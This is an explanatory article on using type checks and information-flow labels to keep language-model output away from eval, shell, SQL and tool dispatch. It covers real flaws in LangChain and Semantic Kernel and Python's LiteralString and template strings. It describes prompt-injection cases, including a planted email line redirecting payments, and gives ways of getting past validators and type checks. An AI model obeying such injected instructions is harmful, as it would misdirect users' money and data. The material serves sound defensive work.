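# Keeping untrusted AI output away from code execution, shell commands, SQL and tool calls with type checks

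## Why is it dangerous to execute what a language model produced?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output has no effect until another program acts on it. In a chat window, that program only displays the text, and a person decides what to do next. Developers now also connect models to functions that run Python code, execute shell commands, query databases or make payments. People usually call a system an AI agent when a model chooses the actions and ordinary code carries them out, but many programs that pass model output to such functions aren't called agents.

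Security engineers call the place where data enters a program a *source*, such as an email, a web page, a user's keyboard or a model's reply. A *sink* is a function where that data can do harm. An *execution sink* is a function that acts on its input as an instruction: code evaluation, a shell, the starting of another process, a SQL query, or a call to one of an agent's tools. A value is *untrusted* if a model produced it or an outsider could have influenced it, and nothing has yet justified trusting it. Type checks are one way to keep untrusted values out of execution sinks. A type checker inspects the code before the program runs and rejects the program if an untrusted value can reach an execution sink without some justification on the way.

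### From text to action

In the simplest arrangement, a program sends a model some text, gets a string back and passes that string to a sink. The commoner arrangement today is function calling, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe briefly: developers give the model descriptions of the available functions, and the model outputs calls to them. Those calls are still only text, typically in JSON, a notation for named fields:

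```json
{"tool": "pay_supplier",
 "arguments": {"supplier": "Norden Paper", "account": "...", "amount": 577.50}}
```

The JSON moves no money until the surrounding program parses it, finds the function that matches the name `pay_supplier`, and calls that function with the arguments to make the bank transfer. This step is called *tool dispatch*.

Suppose a company runs an invoice assistant built this way (an invented one, which will come back in every later section). Suppliers send it emails. It reads each email, queries a database for the matching order, starts a PDF converter on the attachment, evaluates a small calculation to check the total, and calls a payment tool. The model writes the SQL, the file name on the converter's command line, the calculation and the payment request. The calculation might take two lines of Python:

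```python
expression = model.ask("Write the sum that checks this invoice:\n" + email.body)
total = eval(expression)
```

When the model returns `12 * 38.50 * 1.25`, `eval` returns 577.5, as the programmer intended. But `eval` runs any Python expression, so the model's output could also delete files or open a network connection, with whatever permissions the assistant's process has.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose risk lists many software teams use, covers this danger in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. Its first example is model output that goes straight into a shell or into functions such as `exec` and `eval`. The entry also lists SQL queries that a program runs without proper parameterisation (sending the data separately from the query's text), file paths, email templates, and JavaScript or Markdown that a user's browser interprets. The browser and email cases do harm on someone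 else's screen and are a separate subject. Tool calls aren't among these examples but appear in the entry's first scenario, where a chatbot's model passes its reply unchecked to an extension with administrative functions and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

### An attacker's text and the model's own mistakes

An attacker can make the invoice assistant's output go wrong through *prompt injection*, which is text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This works because, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, models operate directly on text and lack a formal way to tell instructions from data. The injection can be direct, when the user types it, or indirect, when it is in something the agent fetches. Indirect injection matters most for the invoice assistant because outsiders write every email it reads. One of them can add a line under the invoice saying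 that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should pay all open balances to the new account today.

The output can also go wrong without an attack. A model can omit the condition from an SQL `UPDATE`, so that the statement changes every supplier's record instead of one, or it can mistake a decimal comma for a thousands separator. OWASP describes a model that invents the name of a software package, after which a developer downloads malware that someone has published under that name. In another OWASP scenario, a user of a chat feature asks for a query that deletes all the tables in the database, the model writes it, and the tables are deleted if nobody checks the query. The program should not have run that query, even though the model made no mistake and nobody injected anything.

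A dangerous command can come from an attacker or from the model's own mistake, and nothing in the string shows which. A `DELETE` without a condition empties the table in either case. Because mistakes are not deliberate, a filter that catches most of them is worth having, but an attacker will look for the one it misses. A check that holds against an attacker also stops an accident of the same form. Some accidents have no suspicious form, however. A payment of the wrong amount to the right supplier is well-formed, and keeping untrusted text out of `eval` does not prevent it. OWASP advises developers to "treat the model as any other user" and validate what comes back from it. Microsoft (2026), in an account of flaws in its own agent framework, goes further and says developers should treat every tool parameter that the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

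### A calculator, twice

The `eval` line above closely resembles real code in LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. Its LLMMathChain component had a model turn a question in words into something computable, then ran the result with Python's `exec`, a function that executes whole programs. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), prompt injection could make the chain execute arbitrary code in all versions through 0.0.131. MITRE, the organisation behind the CVE catalogue of publicly known software flaws, published the entry on 5 April 2023. The matching advisory in the open vulnerability database OSV, *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

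LangChain's developers replaced `exec` with numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. Choosing a sink meant only for arithmetic was sensible, but numexpr's `evaluate` function called Python's `eval` on the string it received without cleaning it first, as the security vendor Miggo's entry *CVE-2023-39631* explains. An advisory for LangChain with the same consequence, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), appeared on 1 September 2023, five months after the first entry. The numexpr developers added a pattern that rejects semicolons, colons, double underscores and opening square brackets, and LangChain made numexpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308. LangChain's documentation page *LLMMathChain* now shows developers how to write a small calculator tool instead. The tool still uses numexpr, but with an empty table of global names and only pi and e defined.

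The second flaw is more instructive because the call to `eval` was unintentional this time. It happened inside a third-party library function that looked like a calculator and accepted a string. The function's declaration didn't distinguish strings that were safe to pass from strings that weren't.

### The same flaw in 2026

The haste of early 2023 doesn't fully explain such flaws, because one of the same kind came to light in February 2026 in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives it a severity of 10, the maximum. Microsoft explains the flaw with a demonstration agent that finds hotels. A user asks for hotels in Paris, and the model returns a call to the search tool with the city set to "Paris". To filter the hotels, the framework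 then wrote a short Python function as text to compare each hotel's city with the one requested, pasted the model's city into that text between quotation marks, and ran the result with `eval`. A "city" containing a quotation mark could end the quoted part early, and Python would read whatever followed as code.

The framework's developers had anticipated this. Before the `eval`, a validator parsed the text, accepted only a single function expression, searched it for a list of dangerous names, and blocked access to Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past it by using names that weren't on the list. The fix, in version 1.39.4, relies mainly on a list of what is allowed: comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic, literal values, and calls to a few safe functions. The only bare name it permits is the function's own parameter. A list of forbidden attributes remains as an extra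 layer. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed some way to influence the agent's input, and the agent had to use this particular in-memory store with its default settings. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in an assessment it added to the record on 20 February.

The hotel tool declared its city parameter as a string. An ordinary type check on the model's arguments would have accepted both "Paris" and an attack, because both are strings.

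The second flaw in Microsoft's post shows how easily developers can create a sink. In the .NET version of the framework, they had accidentally annotated a helper function, which copied files out of an isolated environment, as a tool the model could call. The model's output then determined where on the host machine the file was written, so an attacker who steered the model could place a program where Windows would start it at the next sign-in. The isolation around the model's code remained intact, but the helper could write files outside it. The developers removed the annotation and added a check on the path.

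In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-89g2-xw5c-v95p* (2026) reported that PPTAgent used `eval` to run model-written code with Python's built-in functions still available. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that in July 2026 two researchers at the AI Now Institute got the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's program on the user's machine just by having them review a third-party code library. The agents were in modes that run commands without human approval if the agent judges them safe.

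### Can the model be left to resist?

One possible objection is that the model is at fault, and that a better one would ignore instructions in a supplier's email. Researchers mostly test how well agents ignore such instructions with AgentDojo, a benchmark built by Debenedetti and colleagues. It gives an agent tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), while text planted in the data tries to make it do something else. In one banking task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of the attacker's goals is to have as much money as possible sent to another account. This is almost the same situation as the invoice assistant's. The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 cases. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt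 Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) now puts the number of combinations above 900.

Fixed functions do the scoring. They inspect the simulated world afterwards to see whether the money moved, and no second model gives an opinion (an injection might fool that one too). AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- *benign utility*, the share of errands the agent completes when nobody attacks;
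- *utility under attack*, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the errand without any side effect the attacker wanted;
- *targeted attack success rate*, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

None of these means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, and an incompetent agent has a rate near zero. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fell for the injection but failed to carry it out. A low attack rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates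 near zero in their original evaluations.

A model's resistance to attacks is still useful because it stops low-effort ones, but a programmer cannot rely on it to protect a bank account from a malicious email. Microsoft says "your LLM is not a security boundary". The boundary has to be in the code around the model, where a programmer can at least state the rule.

### Before the program runs, and while it runs

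Such code can apply a rule at two moments. *Run time* is when the program is processing real emails. *Compile time* is earlier, when tools translate or examine the source code and no email has arrived. The validator in Semantic Kernel was a run-time check because it examined each piece of text just before the program executed it. Most runtime policies are also run-time checks. They are rules, such as a limit on the size of a payment, that a program applies just before each action.

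A type checker works at compile time, before the program runs. A *type* is a class of values, such as whole numbers, strings or dates, and a function declares which types it accepts. The checker reads the source code, works out the type of every value from the declarations, and reports any place where a function might receive something it doesn't accept. If a payment tool requires a number for the amount and a line of code passes it a supplier's name, the programmer gets an error message before any payment is made. In languages such as Java and Rust, the compiler won't build a program that fails these checks. Python doesn't require them, but programmers can use a separate checker such as mypy.

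A run-time check can inspect the actual value, so it can determine whether an account number belongs to a known supplier, but it only helps where someone remembered to add it. A type checker works before the program runs, so it can't check the account number itself. It does check every line a value could pass through in the code it examines, including lines that no test has exercised. It also doesn't need a description of what an attack looks like, because it doesn't inspect the text.

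An ordinary type checker accepts `eval(expression)` when `expression` comes from a language model, because the model returns a string and `eval` takes a string. The checker can catch the problem if the model's text has a different type from text the programmer wrote. One way to do this is to add a *trust label* to the type, which records how far the value's sources are trusted. A sink such as `eval` can then require trusted input, and passing it the model's text becomes an ordinary type error, like passing a name where a number is expected.

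## How does a type checker keep an untrusted value out of a sink?

Two labels are enough to begin with, Trusted (T) and Untrusted (U). The type of each string in the invoice assistant combines the ordinary type `String` with one of these labels. A SQL command that the programmer wrote in the source code is labeled T. An email's subject line is labeled U, and so is every reply from the model, whatever the prompt was. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a more lenient rule, which gives a whole conversation the least trusted label of any message sent to the model, so a conversation that has held only trusted text stays trusted. That rule makes sense against an attacker, but it gives no protection from a model that leaves the condition out of an `UPDATE` when no attacker is involved.

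### Which label may stand in for the other

The two labels are ordered, written T ≤ U, and information may keep its label or move from T to U. A trusted string may therefore go wherever the program expects an untrusted one. For example, a function that logs email text must handle any text, so it can safely take the programmer's own. Passing an untrusted string to `run_sql` isn't safe, because `run_sql` executes whatever it receives. Type checkers already support this one-way substitution through subtyping, which also lets a programmer pass a whole number where a function expects a decimal.

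It looks odd that the less trusted label is the higher one. The reason is historical: researchers first worked out these rules for secrets. Information may move from an unclassified file into a secret one but not back, so "secret" is above "unclassified". Biba applied the same idea to trust in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Under his strict policy, a running program may read only information at least as trusted as itself, and may modify only information that is no more trusted than itself. He proved that no chain of such reads and writes can carry information from a less trusted place to a more trusted one. (Biba put high integrity at the top, so his inequalities point the other way.)

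Biba's rules governed programs and files. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) had earlier presented a model for secrecy that also covers single variables. In this model, the label of a combined value is the *join*, written ⊔, of the labels of the values that went into it. With only two labels, T (trusted) and U (untrusted), T ⊔ T is T, and any join that includes a U is U.

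Denning argues that any other rule would contradict itself. If the checker gave the label T to an email's text joined to a trusted string, a programmer could join the email to the empty string and get the same email back with the label T. Two trusted strings make a trusted string, because there is no reason to call a value untrusted when everything in it was trusted.

### The rules and a rejected query

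In a type system, such principles are rules written with the conditions above a line and the conclusion below it. Here `p` and `q` are labels, and `e : p` means that the expression `e` has the label `p`.

```text
  e1 : p      e2 : q
 --------------------                     (concatenation)
  e1 + e2 : p ⊔ q

  e : p      x has label q      p ≤ q
 -------------------------------------    (assignment)
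  x = e   passes

  e : p      p ≤ T
 ------------------                       (sink call)
  run_sql(e)   passes
```

These rules are close to those in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996), though the paper's small language has no sinks as such. A program in that language produces output by assigning to a memory location, so a sink call amounts to an assignment to a trusted location. The last rule is therefore the assignment rule with T in place of `q`.

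Now suppose the invoice assistant looks up an order by the number in an email's subject line:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '" + email.subject + "'"
run_sql(query)
```

The checker works from the inside out:

1. The first piece of SQL is a constant in the source code, so its label is T.
2. `email.subject` has the label U, because the mail library's declaration gives it that label.
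3. By the concatenation rule, the two together have the label T ⊔ U, which is U.
4. The closing quotation mark is T, and U ⊔ T is still U. The whole right-hand side is therefore untrusted.
5. The assignment passes only if U ≤ `q`, where `q` is the label of `query`.
6. The sink call passes only if `q` ≤ T.

No label for `query` satisfies both conditions, because together they require U ≤ T. The checker reports the error on the first line if the programmer declares `query` trusted, and on the second if they declare it untrusted. Volpano and colleagues point out that a checker can collect such inequalities and solve them automatically. The programmer then needs to label the sources and sinks but not every variable between them.

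The checker would reject this program just as firmly if every supplier were honest.

### A trusted command that the model chose

The same three rules accept this program:

```python
answer = model.ask("Has this supplier closed down? Answer yes or no.\n" + email.body)
if answer == "yes":
    run_sql("DELETE FROM suppliers WHERE id = 4711")
```

The string that reaches the database is a constant that the programmer wrote, so its label is T and the sink call passes the type check. But the model's answer determined whether the command ran, and whoever wrote the email may have controlled that answer. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, in which the untrusted value influences the result through a branch without the program copying it. The flow exists even when the branch doesn't run, because an email that makes the model answer "no" also determines what happens to the supplier's record.

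A single yes or no may seem harmless, and sometimes it is. In a loop, however, implicit flows can carry anything. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a program that tests whether a secret number is even and assigns 0 or 1 to a public variable, which copies the secret's last bit. The equivalent for trust copies a whole command:

```python
command = ""
for ch in answer:
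    for letter in ALPHABET:
        if ch == letter:
            command = command + letter
run_sql(command)
```

Everything this program adds to `command` comes from `ALPHABET`, a trusted constant. If `ALPHABET` contains every character in the model's answer, `command` ends up as an exact copy of that answer but is still labeled T. Ordinary parsing and conversion code often has the same form, though few programmers would write this program on purpose.

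To catch it, the checker has to keep a label for the place in the program as well as for the values. Denning credits Fenton with the idea of attaching a security class to the *program counter*, the computer's record of which instruction comes next. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, describe the compile-time version. The *program-counter label*, or `pc`, is the join of the labels of all the conditions that decide whether execution reaches a given line. At the top of a program it is T. The rules change as follows:

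```text
  if e: body           with e : p, check body under  pc ⊔ p
  x = e                needs  p ⊔ pc ≤ q
  run_sql(e)           needs  p ⊔ pc ≤ T
```

With these rules, the checker treats the delete command differently:

1. `answer` has the label U and the constant `"yes"` has the label T, so the comparison `answer == "yes"` has the label T ⊔ U, which is U.
2. Outside the branch `pc` is T. Inside it, `pc` is T ⊔ U, which is U.
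3. The `DELETE` command is a constant and has the label T, as before.
4. The sink call now needs T ⊔ U ≤ T. The left side is U, so the checker rejects the call.

The letter-copying program fails at the line that extends `command`, because that line assigns to a trusted variable while `pc` is U. After an `if` statement, `pc` returns to its previous value, since the next line runs whatever the test's result. The assistant can therefore ask the model a question, branch on the answer, and run a fixed query after the `if` statement.

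The rule also applies when the delete command is inside a helper function. In the version by Volpano and colleagues, commands have types too. A command of type "U cmd" changes only untrusted locations, and a branch with an untrusted condition may contain only such commands. A procedure's type includes the label of its body, so the checker can use the declaration of `delete_supplier` to reject any call to it from such a branch.

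An agent dispatches a tool by looking up a function in a table, roughly `tools[request.name](request.arguments)`. The functions are all the programmer's own, but the model's output determines which one runs. Looking up a function by an untrusted name is equivalent to branching on that name, so a checker that strictly tracks implicit flows has to reject the dispatch of any tool that is a protected sink, even if the dispatcher checks the arguments perfectly.

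### Noninterference

What does a program gain by passing all these rules? Volpano and colleagues proved that it has a property called *noninterference*. Write `m =T n` when two memories `m` and `n` hold the same values in every trusted location, whatever the untrusted ones hold. For every program `c` that passes the checker:

```text
  if    m =T n
  and   c, started in m, finishes in m'
  and   c, started in n, finishes in n'
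  then  m' =T n'
```

Changing only the untrusted inputs can't change any trusted result. If the list of commands sent to the database is one of the trusted locations, a harmless email and a malicious one produce the same list.

The proof uses two facts about programs that pass the type checker. An expression with the label T reads only trusted locations, so it has the same value in both runs. A command of type "U cmd" writes only to untrusted locations, so it can't change a trusted one. The two runs therefore take the same branch of an `if` whose condition is trusted. They may take different branches when the condition is untrusted, but neither branch can change anything trusted. The rest of the proof applies this argument to every step of the execution.

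Earlier researchers had rules for checking programs or definitions of security, and according to Sabelfeld and Myers, Volpano and colleagues were the first to connect the two explicitly. The theorem covers every untrusted input, including those nobody has anticipated, whereas a list of forbidden names, like the one Microsoft's researchers bypassed in Semantic Kernel, blocks only the names its author thought of.

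Noninterference is also much too strict for most useful programs. An invoice assistant that fully satisfied it could not look up the order number in an email or pay the amount on the invoice, because both would let untrusted text affect a protected sink. Real programs need endorsement, a deliberate step that makes an untrusted value trusted by moving its label down from U to T. Palsberg and Ørbæk proposed a cast called `trust` that does this. Volpano and colleagues discuss the cast and concede that their theorem no longer holds for a language that includes it.

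The definition above compares only runs that finish, which makes it *termination-insensitive*. Consider a loop that asks the model again for as long as it answers "wait", followed by a fixed payment. The checker accepts both, because the payment comes after the loop and not inside it. An email that keeps the model answering "wait" will nevertheless stop the payment for good. The *termination-sensitive* form of noninterference rules this out by requiring that two runs with the same trusted inputs either both finish or both run for ever. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the price in one such type system: no loop may have an untrusted condition, and no branch on an untrusted condition may contain a loop. (They put this in terms of secrets, but the rule carries over.)

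How much influence passes through this gap depends on the code around the program. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL, a defence in which one model writes a small program and an interpreter tracks labels while the program runs. Whether the policy blocked a run could depend on a secret, but a single run would reveal only one bit. However, an ordinary Python loop outside the tracked interpreter retried blocked runs, so an attacker could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

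The theorem also doesn't cover timing. It compares final values, not when they appear, so a long email can delay a trusted payment past its due date without changing the payment's contents. Randomness needs more care because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Volpano and colleagues note that a random-number function breaks their theorem if its result may go into a protected variable. Labelling every model reply U confines that randomness to untrusted values. Garby and colleagues, whose labels depend on the conversation, instead prove a probabilistic version of noninterference and check the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

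The most practical gap is an unlabeled sink. A type checker treats `run_sql` as dangerous only because someone declared it so. numexpr's declaration required only a string, so every rule in this section would have let the model's text through to the `eval` behind LangChain's calculator. Denning raises the related concern that a checker can't verify flows the program doesn't specify, such as a write past the end of an array in a language that doesn't check array bounds.

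Finally, a program can satisfy noninterference and still be wrong. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that a system can damage the integrity of its data by computing incorrectly, without any outside influence. If the programmer's formula for VAT is mistaken, the assistant will pay the wrong amount, and that amount will still be labelled T.

### Three strengths of check

Few production languages implement the full set of rules. Programmers more often use one of two weaker checks, each of which lets through some of the attacks above.

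An *opaque wrapper* is the weakest of the three. The programmer defines a type such as `SqlCommand`, whose values only one module can make, and declares that `run_sql` accepts nothing else. The compiler doesn't need to track trust, because a `SqlCommand` and a string are simply different types. It will reject the subject-line query, since joining strings produces a string. But the module's code determines which strings can become commands, so if it offers a function that turns any string into a `SqlCommand`, the type guarantees nothing. Wrapping only the source is weaker still. A `ModelText` type is a useful reminder, but once code takes the plain string out, an ordinary sink will accept it.

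A *taint qualifier* is a label that the checker adds to existing types, with the order and the join built in. An untrusted string is still a string, so the programmer can search it, split it and concatenate it with others, and the resulting strings keep the label. This amounts to the first set of rules above, without `pc`. Python's `LiteralString` is a restricted form of this idea, a type for text that the program builds only from its own constants.

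Full information-flow typing adds `pc`, and with it the theorem.

| Check | Email text joined into a command | Fixed command that runs if the model answers yes | What passing the check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque wrapper | Rejects it if the sink takes only the wrapped type | Accepts it | One module made every value that reaches the sink |
| Taint qualifier | Rejects it | Accepts it | No untrusted value reaches a labelled sink by copying or joining |
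| Information-flow typing | Rejects it | Rejects it | Noninterference |

One reason to settle for less than the last row is that the full rules reject some safe programs. A program might set a trusted variable inside an untrusted branch, then overwrite it with a constant before anyone uses it. The email has no effect on the result, but the checker still rejects the assignment in the branch. Sabelfeld and Myers cite a more sophisticated analysis that accepts such a program. But any checker that never accepts an unsafe program must sometimes reject a safe one, because deciding exactly which programs are secure is as hard as deciding which programs ever finish, a problem that no algorithm solves in general.

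The other reason is that labelling takes work. In *JFlow*, Myers (1999) considered previously proposed languages too restrictive for practical use and noted that none had been implemented. His language added statically checked labels to Java. His 2003 survey with Sabelfeld still found only a few implementations.

Taint qualifiers miss implicit flows, in which an untrusted value affects which code runs without itself reaching a sink. This gap matters more for model output than for a web form, because a web form usually supplies data to a program whose steps the programmer has fixed, while developers often use a model to decide the next step. But a model that can only choose between two fixed commands does far less damage than one that writes SQL, so it makes sense to stop explicit flows first.

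### Labels fixed at compile time and labels carried at run time

A type checker can't always determine a value's label before the program runs. A row in the order database might come from the finance department or from a file that a supplier uploaded, and only the row itself shows which. In such cases, the program can store a label with each value, join labels whenever it combines values, and check the label just before each sink. These labels are *dynamic*, unlike the *static* labels in types.

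It might seem that run-time labels would be the more accurate kind, since they describe what actually happened. For implicit flows they are less reliable. Denning reproduces a short program by Fenton that shows why. In this version, `x` is an untrusted true-or-false value that comes from the model:

```python
go = False
c = False
if not x:
    c = True
if not c:
    go = True
```

Suppose that a value takes on the `pc` label whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch. The two possible runs then look like this:

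| | `x` is true | `x` is false |
|---|---|---|
| After the test of `x` | The branch didn't run: `c` is false, label T | `c` is true, label U |
| After the test of `c` | `go` is true, label T | The branch didn't run: `go` is false, label T |

Either way, `go` ends up equal to `x`, and its label is T. The program can then test `go` and run a delete command, and the check at the sink will pass. The labels don't capture the flow because part of it depends, in each run, on an assignment being skipped, and a program can't relabel a variable on a line it never executes. A type checker examines both branches, so it rejects `c = True` if `c` has the label T and `go = True` if `c` has the label U.

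Garby and colleagues found the same leak in CaMeL half a century later. CaMeL blocks sending an email inside a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. But if the branch only sets a flag and the program skips the branch, the flag keeps its public label. A later branch that depends on the flag can then send the email and reveal the secret.

Denning's way to repair run-time labels was to have the compiler find every variable that a branch could change and insert instructions that raise those variables' labels whether or not the branch runs, which brings back part of the static analysis. Another way is to let the `pc` label rise but never fall for the rest of the run. Labels then rise until the program can hardly use its own results, a problem Sabelfeld and Myers call *label creep*.

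The two kinds of label can also work together. In Jif, the compiler that grew out of JFlow, a type can refer to a label that is an ordinary value in the program and is known only at run time. Such a label can itself become an information channel, so the type system has to control it too. As of 2003, nobody had proved noninterference for any part of Jif that included such labels.

Biba had already encountered the simplest form of label creep. One of the policies in the MITRE report lowers a program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read. Under that policy, an invoice assistant would lose the right to change trusted records as soon as it opened its first email from a supplier. Biba found the policy "rather disagreeable" because a program could regain its trust only by restarting.

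## What do these checks look like in ordinary programming languages, and have they worked?

Few programmers use Jif or a language like it. People who build agents usually write Python, TypeScript, Java, Go or Rust, none of which has trust labels built into its types. But each has some feature that programmers can use to build a *type-level gate*, a sink whose declared parameter type makes the checker reject untrusted values. Most of these gates rely on the fact that an attacker can write an email, and may be able to steer a model's reply, but can't edit the program's source code. A command that appears word for word in the source is therefore safe from that attacker, so the gate only has to distinguish that text from everything else.

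### Python: text that the programmer wrote

Python's check uses a type called `LiteralString`, which Srinivasan and Bleaney proposed in *PEP 675* for functions that run SQL or shell commands. (A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is a document that argues for a change to the language.) A string constant in the source code is a `LiteralString`. A `LiteralString` can be used wherever a `str`, Python's ordinary string type, is expected, but not the other way around. This is T ≤ U again, with `LiteralString` as T and `str` as U.

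The checker works out which strings qualify:

- Adding two `LiteralString` values gives a `LiteralString`. If either side is a plain `str`, the result is a `str`.
- An f-string, Python's notation for inserting values into text, is a `LiteralString` only if every inserted value is one.
- Joining a list of strings gives a `LiteralString` only if the separator and all the items qualify.
- Methods such as `upper`, `strip` and `replace` keep the type if the string and any text passed to them qualify.

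In the invoice assistant, the gate takes one changed declaration:

```python
from typing import LiteralString

def run_sql(query: LiteralString, values: tuple[object, ...] = ()) -> None: ...

reply: str = model.ask("Which order does this email concern?\n" + email.body)

run_sql(reply)                                                  # error: got str
run_sql(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '{reply}'")       # error: got str
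run_sql("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?", (reply,))      # accepted
```

The last call passes the type check because the query is a constant and the model's text is supplied separately, as a value for the database to compare. Code already written this way needs no edits.

A programmer can also build a query in steps. If the program starts with a constant and adds `" LIMIT 1"` when some condition holds, the result is still a `LiteralString`. Srinivasan and Bleaney count this as an advantage over Bandit, a security tool that looks for a constant in the call itself and so flags harmless queries. But the condition may be the model's answer, and `LiteralString`, like other taint qualifiers, doesn't catch that implicit flow.

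An alternative would have been a wrapper type. Python programmers can declare `SafeSQL = NewType("SafeSQL", str)` and make `run_sql` accept only that type, but anyone can then write `SafeSQL(reply)`, and the code will still pass the type check. Srinivasan and Bleaney cite Django, a web framework that marks strings as safe HTML with a function called `mark_safe`, and a published vulnerability, CVE-2020-13596, that shows how the technique can fail.

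Some libraries have adopted the type. Psycopg's *Static Typing* states that `execute`, in this widely used library for PostgreSQL databases, should receive only a literal string. Psycopg has asked for the same in its class for SQL fragments since version 3.1. However, `execute` also accepts raw bytes, so converting a reply to bytes with `reply.encode()` gets it past the check. When the Python Steering Council, which governs the language, approved the proposal, it predicted in *Accepting PEP 675* that it would be hard to restrict popular functions that already accept any `str`, because so much existing code relies on them.

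Containers cause trouble too. In *Further questions on interaction of LiteralString with Generics*, Golubev, writing on behalf of the company that makes the PyCharm editor, asked how to introduce `LiteralString` gradually. His example passes a list of `LiteralString` values and a list of ordinary strings to a function that wants two lists of the same type. The checker reports an error even though the program never uses a database.

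### Getting past the Python check

`LiteralString` exists only for the type checker. At run time, the constant and the model's reply are both plain `str` objects, and nothing distinguishes them. As Edge (2022) noted when Python adopted the proposal, only people who run a type checker benefit from it.

Srinivasan and Bleaney list several ways a programmer can bypass the checker: a `cast`, which makes it accept a type without evidence; a comment that silences the error; and a value of type `Any`, which it accepts everywhere. They also give a working version of the previous section's letter-copying program, which turns any `str` into a `LiteralString`. They accept these workarounds because the type is "not intended to protect against malicious developers". It is meant for well-meaning developers, who would have to write something odd to bypass it, and a reviewer can see what they wrote.

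That argument is good for `cast`, but it is weaker for `Any`, which can enter a program without anyone writing anything odd. Tool requests arrive as JSON, and Python's standard JSON parser has `Any` as its declared result:

```python
request = json.loads(reply)
run_sql(request["query"])        # no error
```

This code looks ordinary, but it sends the model's SQL straight to the database. A programmer can prevent this by declaring the type of the parsed result. With `request: dict[str, str] = json.loads(reply)`, the query has the type `str` and the checker rejects the call. This bypass matters more for agents than the others do, because most agents start by parsing the model's reply as JSON.

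Another weak point is the *stub*, a file that declares the types of a library's functions without containing their code. Type checkers can't compare a stub with the library, so they rely on its declarations. Srinivasan and Bleaney warn stub authors about this, but a line in their own appendix wrongly declares that `lower`, called on any string, returns a `LiteralString`. In a real stub, that error would make checkers accept `reply.lower()` as an argument to every protected function.

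The protection also depends on which type checker a project uses. Srinivasan and Bleaney argued for putting the rule in type checkers partly because people already use them. Mypy had over 7 million downloads in January 2022, compared with fewer than 2 million for Bandit. But mypy's support for `LiteralString` was still in progress when Golubev asked his question, and its release notes for versions 2.2 and 2.3 don't mention the type. A checker that treats `LiteralString` as another name for `str` reports no errors and doesn't warn that the protection is missing.

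Checkers differ in general, too. Pyrefly's *typing conformance comparison*, by the developers of a competing checker, credits pyright with fully passing 136 of 139 tests of Python's typing rules and mypy with 81. These tests cover the whole type system, so they don't settle how either one handles `LiteralString`. A team can find out with one deliberately wrong line:

```python
def gate_works(reply: str) -> None:
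    run_sql(reply)  # type: ignore
```

Both mypy and pyright can report ignore comments that suppress nothing. With that option on, the checker flags this line if it ever stops rejecting the call.

### Template strings

`LiteralString` reports unsafe calls but, as an earlier proposal among the Python Enhancement Proposals observes, its errors don't make the safe alternative any easier to write. Programmers use f-strings because they are convenient. Python 3.14, which came out on 7 October 2025 according to *What’s in which Python*, added a notation that looks almost the same and behaves differently. Baker, van Rossum and colleagues (2024), in *PEP 750*, call it a template string, or t-string:

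```python
cursor.execute(t"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = {reply}")
```

An f-string merges its constant text and inserted values immediately, so the database library receives only the finished text. A t-string produces a `Template` object that keeps the two in separate fields, so the library can decide how to handle each value. In December 2025, *Psycopg 3.3 released* (Varrazzo, 2025) announced support for queries written as t-strings. Psycopg sends each value to the server as a parameter, or quotes and escapes it when it has to insert the value into the query text itself. Mypy added support for t-strings in March 2026 (Mypy, 2026).

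Unlike `LiteralString`, `Template` is a real class, so a function can check for it at runtime and reject a plain string even if nobody uses a type checker. Python also doesn't allow adding a string to a `Template`, because the string could be meant as constant text or as a value.

The `Template` constructor accepts any string, so the type doesn't prove that the constant pieces came from the source code. For example, `Template(reply)` makes the model's whole reply a constant piece. Baker and colleagues allow this deliberately, for programs that load their formats from a file. A gate that requires a `Template` therefore still needs a rule about who may call the constructor, though a reviewer can search for the calls.

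The same idea would suit shell commands. *PEP 787* (Humrich and Coghlan, 2025) proposed it for `subprocess`, Python's standard module for starting other programs. `subprocess.run(t"convert {filename}")` would treat the file name as a single argument, whatever characters it contained. Humrich and Coghlan deferred the proposal after a more ambitious design came up in discussion, one that would offer the convenience of a shell without using one. It was still deferred in August 2026. Python 3.15 is due on 9 October 2026, and a draft of its release highlights from April listed no such feature.

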